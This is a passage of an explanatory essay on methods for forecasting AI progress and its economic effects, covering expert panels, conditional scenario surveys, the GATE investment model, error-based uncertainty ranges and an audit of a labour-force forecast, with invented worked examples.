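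The researchers ranked the questions by how much the answers should change a forecast on average. An event's probability matters as well as its importance, as an invented example with a simpler measure than theirs shows. Suppose a forecaster gives some outcome a 10 percent chance. One event has a 10 percent chance of happening, and would raise the forecast to 28 percent if it happened and lower it to 8 percent if it didn't. The expected change is 0.1 × 18 + 0.9 × 2, or 3.6 points. A second event would raise the forecast to 90 percent but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. Its expected change is about 0.16 points, so it is a much less useful signpost.

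Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. The best question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual, so the answer depended on governments as well as technology. Overall, though, the interviews didn't bring in more of the outside world. Social, political and economic questions made up 24 percent of the interview set, compared with 33 percent of the website set.

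McCaslin and colleagues measured how much people expected to change their minds, not how accurate their forecasts would become. A forecaster who misjudges the importance of electricity will also misjudge the value of a question about it. The study also had a sample of only eight, and the researchers consider the process too laborious for most topics. As the first questions come due in 2030, they hope to check whether people change their forecasts as much as they said they would.

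### What the expert panels found

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year survey of more than 300 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In its first results, the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040 (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Most of the panel's forecasts were far more cautious than those of AI company leaders, who were warning that superintelligence was close.

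Some of the panel's questions are conditional. In June 2026, panelists estimated how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and in what year this would happen if it did. The definition required AI to outperform nearly all professionals at non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median answers of 80 percent and 2050. Together, these imply roughly a 40 percent chance (0.80 × 0.50) of agreement by 2050, rather than 50 percent, because the 2050 date assumes that agreement comes before 2100.

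The panel also covers conditions around AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* includes questions on hiring, company valuations and the building of data centres, and the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* includes a question on when a major government will restrict the release of a model. These forecasts are useful as indicators, but they don't show how a restriction would change the date of AGI. The panel would have to forecast that date both with and without the restriction. Otherwise it forecasts each event separately, which is the weakness of Delphi surveys that Gordon and Helmer wanted to fix.

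A separate survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), did ask conditional questions about the economy. It described three levels of AI ability that the world might reach by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. Economists gave these scenarios average probabilities of 39, 47 and 14 percent. They then forecast the economy overall and in each scenario, and the researchers asked participants to reconsider forecasts that contradicted one another.

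| Group | Growth a year, 2045–2049, overall | Growth if AI progress is rapid | Range if rapid (10th to 90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The economists' median answers put the probability of rapid progress at 14 percent and annual growth at 3.5 percent if it happens and 2.5 percent overall. These answers imply growth of about 2.3 percent if progress is not rapid, since 0.14 × 3.5 + 0.86 × 2.3 is about 2.5. (This is rough, because medians don't combine exactly as averages do.) Raising the probability of rapid progress to 50 percent would raise the overall forecast only to 2.9 percent. But with the probability held at 50 percent, changing growth under rapid progress from 1 to 7 percent moves the overall forecast from 1.7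 to 4.7 percent.

Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Better forecasts of when it will arrive would therefore resolve only part of their disagreement about economic growth. The rest depends on adoption, regulation and other conditions that determine how people use AI.

The researchers invited 4,866 experts and kept 121 in the final sample. The survey was expensive, since they paid participants $100 an hour for a task that took about eight hours. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, and the researchers partly corrected for this by weighting the answers. Nobody can check the accuracy of the forecasts until at least 2030, and most of the conditional forecasts can never be tested directly, because only one scenario can best match what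 happens.

### Combining AI scenarios with scenarios of society

The economists considered three paths for AI but none for the rest of the world. Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024), in *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*, propose writing both. Their example is the atomic bomb. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States used the bomb at the end of a world war. If the same discoveries had come in the early 1930s, the first countries to build a bomb would have faced a depression, the rise of Hitler and Japanese expansion in Asia. The bomb might have deterred a war or started one sooner, and either way the rest of the century would have been very different.

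In their procedure, forecasters write several scenarios for AI and several for the setting in which people will use it, which can be the whole world or a single organisation. They then "inject" each AI scenario into each setting. For example, firms may use AI that can do most bookkeeping to fill vacancies if it arrives when a country is short of workers, but to cut staff if it arrives in a recession. A forecaster who knew exactly what the software could do, but not when it would arrive, could therefore get its effect on jobs badly wrong.

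Four AI scenarios and four settings make 16 combinations, and three possible dates for each make 48, so in practice forecasters have to choose a few. They also make a mistake if they describe the future society without AI and inject AI only at the end, because the society then changes over time but doesn't respond to AI. Virmajoki and Laakkonen want AI and society to interact, which means revising the society after each injection.

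They offer a way of thinking but don't test its accuracy. The evidence on scenarios in general is weak. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* reports that several studies found scenarios useful for developing robust strategies and questioning old assumptions. But fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* summarises a review that found little evidence that such methods work, partly because people in the field have shown little interest in checking. According to Brookings' *The rise of the futurists*, thinking about what is possible instead of what is probable avoids some errors but remains open to many biases. For example, a vivid scenario can seem likely just because it is easy to picture.

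### Letting investment respond

Epoch AI's GATE model, released in 2025, replaces stories with equations. Like World3, it lets each part respond to the others:

1. People divide the world's output between consumption, ordinary machines, AI chips, and research on hardware and software.
2. More chips and better algorithms increase "effective compute", the amount of computation adjusted for efficiency.
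3. Training with more effective compute lets AI do a larger share of all tasks.
4. AI takes over those tasks, people concentrate on the rest, and output rises.
5. People invest some of the extra output, which starts the loop again.

A much simpler, made-up version shows what the loop adds. Suppose an economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions, and each tenfold increase in effective compute lets AI do another 10 percent of them. If AI does a share f of the tasks and has enough chips to do them, workers can move to the remaining tasks, and output rises to 1 / (1 − f) times its old level. When AI does half of the tasks, output has doubled.

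| Spending on compute | Share of tasks AI can do | Output, relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen at its old amount | 50% | 2.0 |
| Doubles along with output | 53% | 2.1 |
| Doubles, and its share of output also rises tenfold | 63% | 2.7 |

In this example, higher output has little effect by itself, and investors' decision to spend a larger share of it on AI has a much greater one. Cotra's 2020 model based spending growth on a trend, whereas GATE calculates how much investment would be worthwhile, given what AI can earn.

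GATE treats the world as one economy, with no elections, wars or rivalry between countries. In its basic form, it also assumes that a single planner foresees the benefits of AI and chooses the investment that is best for everyone. Real investors are uncertain and lose some of the benefits to competitors, so the investment GATE calculates tends to be far higher than what companies actually spend. Optional settings add uncertainty and delays as workers change jobs. Users can also imitate a power shortage or a new law by making computing more expensive or automation slower, but they have to decide how severe it will be.

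Anyone can run the GATE model online for free and change its settings. Choosing those settings is difficult because nobody knows how much computation it would take to automate every task. Nobody has shown that GATE forecasts better than a simple trend, and it is too new for its long-range forecasts to have been tested. For now, it is most useful for finding out which assumptions change the result.

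### Widening the range with past errors

All these methods require someone to think of the condition that changes. A forecaster can also allow for conditions nobody has thought of, by assuming that the new forecast will be as far off as similar past forecasts were.

Suppose a forecaster expects American data centres to need 100 gigawatts in some future year. The forecaster finds ten earlier forecasts of electricity demand in new industries, made equally far ahead, and divides each outcome by its forecast. The results, invented for this example, are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6 and 2.0. Multiplying the 100-gigawatt forecast by these ratios gives a range from 60 to 200 gigawatts.

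With only ten past errors to draw on, an 80 percent range should run from the lowest result to the highest, 60 to 200. If the new error comes from the same process as the old ones, the outcome is equally likely to fall into any of the 11 gaps below, between and above the ten results. The full range covers nine of these gaps, so it has an 82 percent chance of containing the outcome. Dropping the lowest and highest results leaves a range of 70 to 160, which covers seven gaps and has only a 64 percent chance.

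There is better evidence for this method than for the others. Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017) tested it on the US Energy Information Administration's energy projections and found that a bell curve fitted to past errors described the uncertainty better than the range of the agency's own scenarios. The method also takes little work where someone has kept old forecasts and compared them with the outcomes.

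For AI, though, few old forecasts have known outcomes, and many of those missed in the same direction for the same reason. Ten forecasts that all failed to foresee reasoning models provide much less information than ten independent mistakes. A range based on errors from calm decades will also be too narrow if the next decade brings a war or AI that speeds up its own development. Widening the range also doesn't help forecasters choose which signposts to watch.

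Forecasters can also widen a range to include disagreement between experts. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, Karger and colleagues found that about half of the total variation came from each expert's own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between experts. If the forecasts are roughly bell-shaped, a range based only on a typical expert's uncertainty should be made about 1.4 times as wide (the square root of 2) to reflect both. The wider range still leaves out any error that all the experts share.

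### An audit of one forecast

In the survey by Karger and colleagues, experts expect that if AI progress is rapid, the share of American adults who have a job or are looking for one will fall from 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050. They attribute roughly half of the fall, about 10 million jobs, to AI. Economists gave rapid progress only a 14 percent chance, so they did not think 55 percent was the most likely outcome overall, though readers could easily mistake this conditional forecast for a prediction of what will happen.

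An audit starts by listing the background conditions and marking how the forecast treats each one, using the four treatments from Ogburn's case where they apply.

| Background condition | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Ageing of the population | Probably continued on trend |
| Adoption of AI, including regulation and social norms | Responding to AI, by an amount left to each expert |
| Electricity and other infrastructure | Left to each expert, some of whom mentioned bottlenecks |
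| Government support for workers | Varied in separate questions about six policies |
| Retirement, immigration and family life | Left to each expert |
| Wars, pandemics and recessions | Left to each expert |

Adoption and the size of the working-age population probably matter most. Adoption determines how much of AI's ability reaches the workplace, and experts disagreed more about the effects of capable AI than about its arrival. Ageing seems to explain most of the fall that they didn't attribute to AI. Later retirement or more immigration could offset some of that fall, much as women entering paid work made the American labour force of 1975 larger than forecasters had expected.

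The fall of 7 points divides into about 3.5 from AI and 3.5 from everything else. The table varies each part, using invented amounts.

| | AI's effect is half as large | AI's effect is as forecast | AI's effect is twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other causes as forecast | 56.8% | 55.0% | 51.5% |
| Other causes half as large | 58.5% | 56.8% | 53.3% |

Adding the parts assumes that they don't affect each other, but they probably do. In a country with fewer young workers, employers have more reason to adopt AI, and people who lose their jobs to it can find new ones more easily. A government could also change the result by paying everyone a basic income, which might lead some people to stop looking for work.

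The forecast with its conditions restored would read: "Economists see about a 14 percent chance that AI will surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. If it does, about 55 percent of American adults will be working or looking for work in 2050. The figure could plausibly be from 51 to 59 percent, depending mainly on how widely employers use AI and how many people are of working age. A major war, a long depression or a large new income programme could take it outside that range."
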